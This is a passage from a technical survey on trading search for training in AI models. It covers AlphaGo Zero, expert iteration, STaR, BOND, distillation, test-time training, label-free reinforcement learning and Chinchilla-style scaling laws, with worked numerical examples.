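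1. From the current position, run 1,600 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation moves down the tree by choosing the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value found so far after that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits.
2. When a simulation reaches a new position, run the network on it once and add the resulting v to the averages along the path.
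3. Convert the visit counts into move probabilities π, proportional to N^(1/τ), where τ is a temperature. Draw the next move from π.
4. Play to the end and record the winner as z, which is +1 or −1.
5. Adjust the weights θ to lower (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖². The first term trains the value estimate, the second trains the move probabilities, and the third keeps the weights small.
6. Use the new weights to play the next games.

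Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the search visits them 200, 1,360 and 40 times. With τ = 1, the targets are 0.125, 0.85 and 0.025, so training shifts most of the probability from the first move to the second. The search can correct the network because it evaluates positions several moves ahead, where a move's consequences are easier to see. The rules also determine who won each game, so the value estimates never depend only on the network's own predictions.

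The first run took three days and 4.9 million games, with about 0.4 seconds of search per move. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games. The table gives its Elo rating in a tournament with 5 seconds per move, along with the ratings of earlier versions. Without search, the network played its most probable move.

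| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015, searched with 176 graphics processors in this tournament. The new network used one forward pass per move and was rated only 89 Elo points lower, so training had taught it much of what search provides. AlphaGo Zero's rating still fell by 2,130 points without search. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though a gap that wide can't be measured directly. The gap is partly due to the tournament's 5 seconds per move, which allowed many more simulations than the 1,600 per move used in training.

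*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to other games with AlphaZero. AlphaGo Zero had used a new network to generate games only if it won 55 per cent of test games against the current one. AlphaZero updated a single network continually and used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. Most of the hardware ran searches, with 5,000 of Google's TPU chips generating games and 64 newer ones training the network.

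In 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero also improved more than Stockfish when both had more time per move. Training on search results can therefore replace some of the search at inference and also make additional search more useful.

### Expert iteration

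*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) calls the general form of this cycle expert iteration. The search is the expert and the network is the apprentice. In each round, the apprentice generates positions, the expert searches from them, and a new apprentice learns to imitate the expert and then guides the search in the next round.

They tested it on a 9 × 9 board of Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. (Andy Jones later used Hex to measure how much search a given amount of training can replace.) Their first expert ran 10,000 simulations per move without a network. After training on 400,000 of its moves, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against it, so one forward pass could replace the search. When the network then guided the search, the combination beat the original search in 97 per cent of games. Using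 the network doubled the search time, but doubling the number of simulations in the original search would have won only 56 per cent of games.

Training a network on the full distribution of search visits, rather than only on the move the search chose, also made it 50 Elo points stronger, although both versions predicted the chosen move about equally well. When two moves are almost equally good, the full distribution penalises the network very little for preferring the wrong one, so training can concentrate on decisions that matter.

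### Keeping a model's own correct solutions

*STaR* (2022) applied the cycle to language models, using a large set of questions and answers but no worked solutions:

1. Show the model a few worked examples, then have it write reasoning and an answer for each question.
2. Keep the reasoning that leads to the right answer.
3. For each question it got wrong, reveal the answer as a hint and have the model write reasoning that leads to it.
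4. Fine-tune on both sets of reasoning and repeat.

The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) compares STaR's gains to those from fine-tuning a model 30 times larger. Later versions of STaR mostly drop the hints and draw more samples. *AdaSTaR* (2025) explains that some retrain the original model in every round, while others continue training the latest one.

Without hints, the method is close to reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the average log-likelihood gradient over its correct samples is ∇ log p, which points in the same direction as ∇p, the gradient of the expected reward. The two methods diverge as training continues, because the saved solutions come from an earlier version of the model.

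The filter works only if the model produces enough correct solutions. GPT-2 produced too few to start the process, even on arithmetic. The filter is also less useful when answers are easy to guess, since about half of worthless reasoning on yes-or-no questions ends in the right answer and passes.

*Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes an extension that trains on majority-vote answers and so needs no answer key. Another extension, V-STaR, also keeps the wrong solutions and uses them to train a verifier. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* reports that V-STaR improved test accuracy by 4 to 17 per cent on common mathematics and coding benchmarks.

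While developing R1, DeepSeek tried an approach closer to AlphaGo Zero's, but couldn't get repeated rounds of search and training to keep improving the model. It split answers into steps, searched over them with a trained value model, and used the results to train both the policy and the value model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, there were far more possible continuations than in a board game, and capping the number explored left the search stuck on poor solutions. The value model guided every step of the search, but an accurate one was hard to train. Search with an already trained value model could still improve answers at inference.

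### Training a model to match best-of-N

Best-of-N provides a simpler expert, since it compares only complete answers. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, trained a model to produce in one sample what best-of-N would select from many. Let F(y) again be the probability that a fresh sample scores no higher than y. Leaving out ties, the best-of-N distribution is

π_N(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp((N − 1) log F(y))

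This is the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning with reward log F(y) and penalty strength β = 1/(N − 1), so a larger N means a weaker penalty. The reward depends only on an answer's rank, and it drops further for bad answers than it rises for excellent ones. An answer at the 1st percentile gets −4.6, a median answer −0.7, and the best possible answer 0.

There are two natural ways to fit this distribution. Fine-tuning on the winning answers minimises KL(π_N‖π), which pushes the model to cover every kind of winner but can spread its probability too widely. Minimising KL(π‖π_N) leads to a policy-gradient method that concentrates on likely winners but can make the outputs too uniform. Sessa and colleagues combined the two and came close to the target on both measures in a summarisation task.

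The method also avoids drawing a large number of samples, N, for each prompt. The better of two best-of-N answers is equivalent to the best of 2N, so a model that learns to match the best of two of its own answers, then repeats this from each new starting point, would match best-of-1,024 after ten rounds if each round worked perfectly. The practical version needs only three samples per prompt at each step. In experiments, the reward kept rising with this method, but levelled off when training towards a fixed N of 4, 8 or 16. Google used the method for several of its open Gemma models in 2024.

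### Copying the solutions of a reasoning model

A student can also learn from a different, stronger model. DeepSeek generated 800,000 samples with R1 and fine-tuned smaller models on them for two or three epochs, without reinforcement learning. For comparison, it trained Qwen2.5-32B directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The table shows the percentage of problems each version solved.

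| Training of the 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, vote over 64 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

At 512 responses per step, the reinforcement-learning run had to generate and train on over five million responses. Distillation processed finished samples at most 2.4 million times, counting repeats, and the student generated none of them. But distillation also requires a teacher. DeepSeek puts the post-training of R1-Zero and R1 at 147,000 GPU-hours in total, or $294,000 at rental prices, excluding the pretraining of their 671-billion-parameter base model. The comparison therefore shows that distillation is the better choice for a small model when a strong teacher already exists. DeepSeek expects that producing a stronger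 teacher will still require larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### Grading the student's own attempts

A student that learns only from a teacher's solutions never practises recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation has the student write the responses and the teacher grade every token. The usual loss is

L = E[ Σ_t Σ_v π(v | y_<t) log( π(v | y_<t) / π_T(v | y_<t) ) ], with y drawn from π

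Here π is the student, π_T is the teacher, y_<t is the student's text so far, and v ranges over possible next tokens. Reinforcement learning with a final reward gives one number for a whole response, whereas this loss shows which token went wrong.

Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that the Qwen3 developers got better results with distillation than with reinforcement learning, using about a tenth of the GPU-hours. Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* gives similar figures for a mathematics model, which reached 70 per cent on the 2024 AIME with 1,800 GPU-hours instead of 17,920.

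In a controlled comparison, *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that such savings depend heavily on the teacher. They counted all training FLOPs for GRPO and on-policy distillation. GRPO takes 10N FLOPs per token for a student with N parameters, which is the usual 8N plus 2N to recompute the token's probability. On-policy distillation adds a forward pass through the teacher, so with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, each token takes almost five times as many FLOPs as in GRPO.

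When the teacher was an existing reasoning model, GRPO usually outperformed distillation. On a coding benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter student reached 46.4 per cent with 0.6 exaFLOPs of GRPO (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations). Distillation from an 8-billion-parameter teacher peaked at 36.7 per cent after 45.7 exaFLOPs. The students' responses also tended to grow until they hit the length limit, which further increased the compute used. The main exception was distillation with one response per prompt instead of eight, which beat GRPO on mathematics but not on code or mixed tasks.

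GRPO outperformed distillation even on problems that the teacher usually solved and a 1.7-billion-parameter student had failed in all 32 attempts. One would expect distillation to do best on these problems, but a student with a success rate as high as 9 per cent could still fail 32 times in a row, so GRPO may have found some correct solutions to reinforce.

The results reversed when the teacher was a later version of the student, trained with GRPO. GRPO had needed 10.1 exaFLOPs to bring the 4-billion-parameter model to 33.9 per cent on a set of mathematics competitions. Distilling the trained version back into the original model reached the same score with 0.2 exaFLOPs, about 50 times less. This saving has no use on its own, because the developer already has the trained model, but it means that specialists can be merged with little extra compute. Training one model for mathematics and another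 for code took 10.7 exaFLOPs, and distilling both into a single model took another 0.55. Together, these steps matched the score of joint GRPO training with 42 per cent less compute. With four specialists, the saving was 32 per cent. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 combine specialists in this way.

### When distillation pays for itself

Whether distillation saves money depends on the number of questions and on the relative costs of the teacher and the student, as *MENTOR* (2025) notes. If both procedures give equally good answers, absorbing the expensive one pays when

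C_train < Q × (c_old − c_new)

C_train is the full cost of the distillation, including generating the data. Q is the number of questions the new model will answer, and c_old and c_new are the costs per question before and after.

Take an invented service that runs a 10-billion-parameter model with best-of-16 and writes 2,000 tokens per answer. Its developers want to distil this into single answers, using 200,000 training questions and two epochs. Ignoring the scorer, the FLOP rules give:

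- Old cost per question: 16 × 2,000 × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 6.4 × 10¹⁴.
- New cost per question: 4 × 10¹³, a saving of 6.0 × 10¹⁴.
- Generating the training data: 200,000 × 6.4 × 10¹⁴ = 1.28 × 10²⁰.
- Training on 800 million tokens: 8 × 10⁸ × 6 × 10¹⁰ = 4.8 × 10¹⁹.
- Break-even point: 1.76 × 10²⁰ / 6.0 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 293,000 questions.

Distillation breaks even after 293,000 questions, which would take about seven hours for a service with a million questions a day and almost ten months for one with a thousand, by which time a newer model may have replaced the distilled one. Most of the cost is in generating the data, so a service that had saved its earlier best-of-16 answers would break even after 80,000 questions. If the distilled model still needs best-of-4 to match the old quality, the saving per question shrinks and the break-even point rises to about 367,000.

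### What the weights can't absorb

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a network that answers directly can't do arbitrarily long serial computations, such as tracking cups through a thousand swaps. Ladders in Go, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, pose a similar problem. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. A plausible reason is that following a ladder means repeating one simple step many times, which is hard to do in a single pass.

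A network can fall well short of the search it imitates. Anthony and colleagues cite an earlier Atari network that did so even after training on 800,000 of the search's moves. Distillation between language models has mostly passed on written reasoning instead of eliminating it. Models distilled from R1 still write out long solutions. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes an experiment in which a student model learned its teacher's shorter reasoning without performing worse. Shortening the reasoning removes steps that the model doesn't need, which is easier than doing all the necessary steps in a single pass.

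Imitation can also reduce variety. Suppose a rare method accounts for 1 per cent of a model's correct solutions to a problem, and the training set keeps four of those solutions. There is a 96 per cent chance that none of the four uses it, and further rounds make the method rarer. According to *EpiCaR* (2026), STaR also often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

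Errors in the verifier are more dangerous once they enter the weights. In the earlier example with one high-scoring wrong answer in a thousand, the model would be right 98 per cent of the time after four perfect rounds of best-of-2 distillation, but only 36 per cent of the time after ten. Someone using ordinary best-of-N could fix this by drawing fewer samples, whereas the distilled model would need retraining. DeepSeek saw a similar effect when it trained with a learned reward for helpfulness, as the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

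### When search still helps, and why the cycle stalls

Search still improves a trained model's results when it adds something that a single attempt lacks, such as the actual continuations, an exact check, or other attempts with different mistakes. On the 2024 AIME, a majority vote over 64 samples raised R1 from 79.8 to 86.7 per cent and its 32-billion-parameter student from 72.6 to 83.3. The same vote raised GPT-4o, which had no comparable training in reasoning, only from 9.3 to 13.4. If search still produces a large gain, it is worth continuing to use, and the model has more to learn from another round of training.

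According to Anthony and colleagues, progress depends on how much better the search is than the current network and how close the next network comes to that search. If search adds 300 Elo points to the current network's strength and the next network is 300 points weaker than the search, progress stops. This can happen because the network is too small or has trained on too few search results, and a larger network or more data may restart progress.

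The cycle also stops if search no longer finds anything better. Keeping only correct solutions adds little on problems the model always solves, and nothing on those it never solves. Self-play partly avoids this in Go because the opponent improves along with the program, so the games stay suitably difficult. A fixed set of mathematics problems eventually stops yielding useful training data, so developers have to add harder problems, give hints as STaR did, or search longer on the unsolved ones.

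## Learning from the context or updating weights during inference

Self-play and distillation improve a model before it receives the next user's question. A model can also learn during inference, from material specific to the current question. It can use that material in its context without changing its weights, or the system can train on the material and update some weights before answering.

### How attention can carry out a gradient step

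If a prompt contains a few solved examples, a language model can often handle the next case in the same way. In this process, called in-context learning, the weights don't change, but the model behaves somewhat as if it had trained on the examples. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that the resemblance can be exact for a simple kind of attention.

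Take the model ŷ = wx, with a single weight w, and some examples (x_i, y_i). One gradient step of size η on the loss ½ Σ (wx_i − y_i)² changes the weight by

Δw = η Σ (y_i − wx_i) x_i

If w starts at zero, the prediction for a new input x is then

ŷ = η Σ y_i (x_i x)

Attention has the same form. It compares a query with each token's key and adds up the tokens' values, each weighted by how well its key matches. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, which normally rescales the matches to add up to 1. Suppose each example is one token that holds both x_i and y_i. If the layer's weights make x_i the key, ηy_i the value and the new input x the query, the layer outputs exactly what the model would predict after one gradient step.

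With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.2, gradient descent gives Δw = 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, so it predicts 6 for the input 3. In the attention layer, the input 3 matches the two keys with strengths 3 and 6, and the output is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6. (von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the examples instead of adding it up, so their version needs a step size of 0.4 to predict 6.)

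One step is enough here only because the step size suits the inputs. Given (2, 4) and (4, 8), which follow the same rule, the layer predicts 24 for the input 3 instead of 6. In experiments, trained attention layers and ordinary gradient descent both became less accurate in this way when the inputs were larger than in training.

von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of random regression tasks, most of them with ten examples of ten-dimensional inputs. Nothing in the training objective mentioned gradient descent, but the layer's weights, once rescaled, matched the construction so closely that averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. Deeper networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and behaved like a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal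 In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of linear attention can't do better than one such step.

It is much less clear whether large language models learn this way. The match with gradient descent was worse with softmax attention and normalisation, which ordinary transformers use. When x and y arrived as separate tokens, as they would in text, a two-layer network performed like one gradient step instead of two, apparently because it used its first layer to copy each pair into one token. This evidence all comes from small networks on simple regression, and von Oswald and colleagues expect gradient descent to explain only part of a more complex process.

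Given three English sentences with French translations, a language model mostly uses them to identify the task, since a gradient step on three sentences could hardly teach it French. The construction instead describes using examples to fit a new rule. It proves that a forward pass can contain a small training run, but it doesn't show that in-context learning in a pretrained language model usually works that way.

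### Training on the test input

Test-time training changes the actual weights. The basic procedure is as follows:

1. Build a training problem from the test input, with a loss that doesn't need the input's correct answer.
2. Take one or more gradient steps on some of the weights.
3. Answer with the updated weights.
4. Restore the old weights, or keep the new ones for later inputs.

The loss might reward the model for filling in a hidden part of the input, for giving consistent answers to altered versions of the input, or for being confident. The update can change all the weights, but Niu and colleagues also list methods that change only the normalisation layers or a small adapter.

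*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of updating a model during inference to locally weighted regression in the 1970s, which refits a model to the training examples nearest to each test input. The refitted model only has to handle the current input, rather than every possible input as a fixed model does.

In 2020, Yu Sun and colleagues showed that a network could cope better with data unlike its training set by training on the unlabelled test input with a self-supervised task. This helps when the self-supervised task and the real one share internal features, so that training on the first also improves performance on the second.

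In 2024, Akyürek and colleagues applied test-time training to the ARC puzzles, updating a model's weights to fit each puzzle's hidden rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow the rule and asks the solver to apply it to a new grid. The pairs come with answers, so they can serve as training data, but there are too few to train on directly, so the method transforms them to make more. With three pairs, for example, treating each in turn as the test gives three training problems, and the eight rotations and reflections of a grid turn these into 24. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, generated easier variants of each competition problem and trained on them with reinforcement learning. It reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

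### Layers that train while they read

A network can also perform small updates continuously as it reads. Some layers keep a matrix W as their memory, and change it at every token t with

W_t = W_{t−1} + η (y_t − W_{t−1}x_t) x_tᵀ

where x_t and y_t are two vectors that the layer computes from the token. This is a gradient step on the error ½‖Wx_t − y_t‖², known as the delta rule. Linear attention follows the same formula without the correction −W_{t−1}x_t.

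The correction matters when the text repeats itself. In the example above, linear attention's weight is 2 after the two examples, but rises to 3.6 if (2, 4) appears again. With the delta rule, the weight is 1.68 after two examples and 1.94 after the repeat, approaching the correct value of 2. W stays the same size however long the text is, while ordinary attention stores data for every token. However, a matrix with d columns can store exact values for at most d independent keys.

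End-to-end test-time training updates a transformer's ordinary weights during inference. As the network processes a long text, it trains on predicting the next token. This stores much of the text's content in the weights, so attention only has to cover a short window. Training before inference optimises the network to predict well after such updates.

The FLOP rules give a rough idea of when updating the weights would save computation. If the updates cover all N parameters, reading takes 6N operations per token instead of 2N, an increase of 4N. In a network about 8,000 wide, full attention adds the same amount per token, on average, when the text is roughly 200,000 to 260,000 tokens long, depending on the shape of the layers. For shorter texts, training takes more operations than attending to everything, though each token of the answer then takes fewer.

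### Reinforcement learning without labels

When a question has no label, the model's most common answer can serve as one. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers to each test question, treated the most common one as correct, and trained the model with GRPO on 32 of the samples. The reward was 1 if an answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. They trained separately on each benchmark's questions, without the answer key, then tested the model on the same questions. The table shows single-attempt accuracy (%) before and after training.

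| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

This takes a lot of inference. With 64 answers in each of 80 passes, a model wrote 5,120 answers to every AIME problem. After training, single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were more accurate than a majority vote over 64 answers from the original model on every benchmark tested, so the model learned more than to reproduce its original votes. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so learning from problems with a correct vote can help on the others, and the votes improve during training.

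Part of the improvement probably came from learning to finish answers within the 3,072-token limit. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9 per cent of the problems on the easiest level of MATH-500, a smaller share than on the three levels above it, and wrote 2,339 tokens on average. After training, it solved 71.2 per cent with an average of 624 tokens. On the hardest level, accuracy rose from 22.3 to only 39.2 per cent.

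Zuo and colleagues also explain why wrong votes do less harm than one might expect. On the AIME, the vote was initially right for 37 per cent of problems, but 92 per cent of the individual rewards were right, because even when the vote was wrong, most wrong answers differed from it and correctly got zero.

That figure makes the signal look better than it is. Suppose the vote picks a wrong answer that 17 per cent of the samples give, while 10 per cent give the right answer and the rest are scattered among other wrong answers. Then 73 per cent of the rewards are correct, but every positive reward goes to the wrong answer the vote picked, so training on that problem still pushes the model towards it.

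### How mistakes reinforce themselves

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when this training is repeated. With a KL penalty of strength β, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). Each round starts from the model produced by the last, so the odds are multiplied again. If a wrong answer has probability 0.3, the right one 0.2 and β is 1, three full rounds bring the wrong answer to 90 per cent and the right one to 3. Real updates stop short of the optimum in each round, but the paper proves that if the majority answer stays the same and keeps gaining probability, the model ends up giving only that answer. Drawing more samples doesn't prevent this, because a larger vote picks the model's most probable answer more reliably. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026)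 describes the same cycle and breaks it by checking answers with a tool before the vote.

A model trained on votes among its own answers can become more consistent but less accurate, and this failure can spread from one problem to all of them. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base this way for 600 steps. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but led to this failure with 512 or more. The paper attributes the failure to parameters that move every answer in the same direction. Such a parameter receives the voting signal from all the problems, whereas one that affects a single problem receives only that problem's share.

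The extreme case is a model that always gives the same answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows Qwen2.5-3B correctly working out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose and then answering 0. It also answered 0 to a mechanics problem, and received the full reward both times because all its samples agreed.

Training on small sets of problems is safer, which suits test-time use. When He et al. trained a model on 32 problems whose votes were nearly all wrong, its accuracy on two other benchmarks still rose. They think that training on so few problems changes the model only locally, and that giving its most common answer more often helps on other questions where that answer is right.

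But small test sets don't remove the risk. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, ran four methods on five models and six benchmarks. They scored the final model from each run, since someone without labels can't tell which earlier version was best. Counting the outcomes in their results gives:

| Method | Source of the reward | Improved | Ended below the starting model | Collapsed |
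|---|---|---|---|---|
| RENT | The model's confidence | 7 | 12 | 11 |
| TTRL | Majority vote | 23 | 4 | 3 |
| Co-Reward | Votes across rephrased questions | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| PC-Dr.DPO | Agreement among samples, with smaller updates when it is weak | 27 | 1 | 2 |

PC-Dr.DPO, Wang and colleagues' own method, takes more cautious steps when the samples disagree, which limits the damage from an unstable vote. It can't detect a wrong answer that nearly all the samples agree on.

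### Training on one open problem

An outside check removes the dependence on votes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' method, TTT-Discover, trains a model on a single open problem while searching for its solution. The problem must have a numerical score that a program can compute, such as the running time of some code. The method runs for 50 steps, and each step goes as follows:

1. Choose eight starting points from a store of earlier solutions, favouring those that scored well or led to good results but keeping some that the search has rarely tried.
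2. Have the model write 64 new attempts from each one, and score them.
3. Add the attempts to the store, and update a small adapter on the model.

The aim is to find one excellent solution, so the average score doesn't matter. The training objective is therefore log E[exp(βR)], where R is the score of an attempt and a larger β puts more emphasis on the best attempts. Suppose three attempts score 0, 1.0 and 1.2. Ordinary reward training compares each score with the mean and reinforces both of the better attempts. With β = 10, this objective gives the three attempts weights of −1.0, −0.6 and +1.6, so it discourages the attempt that scored 1.0 and reinforces only the best one.

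The method improved the upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a 1955 combinatorics question, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. It used the open model gpt-oss-120b and cost about $500 per problem. Drawing 25,600 independent samples from the same model was enough to lower the bound to 0.380906. In a past competition to speed up a GPU program, the method's code ran in 1,161 microseconds on one type of chip, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. The method didn't beat the best known results on a second inequality or in another GPU competition.

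The GPU task also separates the effect of training from the effect of reusing earlier solutions. Every version drew the same number of samples. These times come from the researchers' own timing set-up, so the best time differs slightly from the official result.

| Training during the search | Reuses earlier solutions? | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 5,352 |
| New objective | No | 5,274 |
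| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| New objective | Yes | 1,203 |

Training achieved almost nothing without reuse, but cut the time by 42 per cent with it. Each figure is the best result of one run, so small differences mean little. Training with a small adapter also roughly triples the operations per sample. More samples alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap, because scores with fixed weights stopped improving.

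Updating a large model for every problem takes a lot of compute. In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) train only a small model that suggests changes of strategy, while a larger frozen model writes the programs.

### Context, weights and selection compared on tables

Ning and colleagues' tabular networks allow a more direct comparison, because the same labelled rows can go into the context or serve as training data. The labels also make updating safer, because the procedure can test the updated weights on held-out rows and restore the original weights if no updated version does better.

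DiagScale improved three networks by updating very few parameters. It learns one multiplier for each dimension in which attention compares a query with a key, which changes which rows count as similar. On TabPFN-3, it trained about 12,700 of 58.3 million parameters and gained 26 Elo points, compared with 25 for updating all of them. It gained 82 points compared with 77 on a second network, and 20 compared with 28 on a third. DiagScale took about as long to fit as the full update.

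Averaging 32 predictions instead of the usual eight gained 21 points and took only 1.7 GPU-hours, but averaging more brought no clear improvement. Combining 96 different configurations gained much more when a selection procedure used held-out labels to choose among them. A plain average of the same 96 increased the error by 3.7 per cent. The selection procedure lost its advantage when it had only an eighth of the held-out labels.

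Changing the context had the least predictable effect. On one large table, choosing rows by attention cut the loss by 65 per cent compared with using the same number of random rows. On another, the same method raised the loss from 0.015 to 0.230, while random rows gave 0.016. Many queries had retrieved the same few rows, and a class that made up 1.7 per cent of the data typically filled 40 per cent of the context. Adding synthetic rows, or rows that the model had labelled itself, did not consistently help.

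Switching to a better network improved scores more than any of these methods. TabFM, with its weights frozen, scored higher than TabPFN-3 with both DiagScale and selection, and took 19 GPU-hours compared with 253 for TabPFN-3. It was also hard to predict which tables would benefit from these methods. Models using 21 properties of the data and predictions explained at most about 1 per cent of the variation in gains.

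### Preparing weights for fast updates

Ordinary training finds weights that work well as they are. Meta-learning looks for weights that work well after an update. For an update on some context data, its objective is

min_θ E[ L_new(θ − η ∇L_context(θ)) ]

where L_new is the loss on new inputs from the same task. Suppose half of all tasks follow y = 2x and half follow y = −2x. Ordinary training of a single weight settles at zero, which is wrong for both. Zero is still a good starting point if one step of the right size leads to 2 or −2, and meta-learning can also learn that step size. Training through an update requires a gradient of a gradient, which makes it expensive. According to von Oswald and colleagues, adapting only the output layer often works nearly as well, provided that earlier training has produced good internal features.

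Ordinary fine-tuning can prepare a model for label-free updates too. In He and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B's rewards were almost all wrong by step 200, while those of a same-sized model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed more than 80 per cent correct throughout. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from reinforcement learning with real labels. A short label-free run could therefore help developers choose a base model.

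### Forgetting and the cost of separate weights

If a system keeps its updates, learning from one question can make its answers to earlier ones worse. Wang and colleagues save a model's answers to a question once all its samples agree. If a later vote on that question gives a different answer, they train on the saved answers instead. Without this safeguard, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 58.4 to 56.3 per cent. If the saved answer is wrong, however, the safeguard preserves the mistake.

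Restoring the original weights after each question avoids forgetting, but the system must then repeat the training each time. A service could instead keep separate weights for each user, but a full copy of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. An adapter of the size used in TTT-Discover would take about 1.1 gigabytes if the model's matrices are about 8,000 wide.

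Separate weights also make it harder to serve many users together. Normally, a server reads the weights from memory once and uses them for a whole batch of requests. If each of 32 users had a full copy, the server would have to read 4,480 gigabytes to generate one token for each user. With a shared model and 32 adapters, it would read about 176 gigabytes, a quarter more than the shared model alone requires.

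## Dividing a compute budget between training and inference

Generating sixteen answers to every question, or one very long answer, uses compute that a developer could have put into a larger model or a longer training run. Researchers compare these options by fitting scaling laws, which are formulas that predict performance from a model's size and the compute it uses. The best-known scaling law omits inference, and later ones include parts of it.

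### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted their pretraining loss with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from using a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

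With a fixed training budget of C = 6ND FLOPs, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. The loss is lowest when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split of a compute budget C, making the model 1 per cent larger would help as much as training it on 1 per cent more text. The best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best number of tokens as C^(α/(α+β)). The fitted exponents were 0.46 and 0.54, and two methods that estimated the best size directly from the training runs gave values even closer to 0.5. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make the model about three times larger and train it on about three times as many tokens. For the same increase, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times as many parameters and only 1.8 times as many tokens, partly because they used the same learning-rate schedule for every run.

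Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 10 billion parameters should train on about 205 billion tokens, which is the source of the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. They tested their estimates by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size but scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0 per cent.

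The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is only approximate. For Gopher's compute budget, the fitted formula gives a best size of 40 billion parameters, or 60 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats 20 as calibrated on real training runs rather than derived from the fitted coefficients. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) note that others have confirmed that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, but that the best ratio is lower for high-quality data.

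### Adding a lifetime of inference

The Chinchilla law finds the best model for a given training budget, but the developer also pays for every answer. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, fixed the loss that a model had to reach and minimised the total

6ND + 2N·D_inf

where D_inf is the number of tokens the model will read and write over its lifetime. The optimum satisfies

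αA/N^α = (1 + D_inf/3D) · βB/D^β

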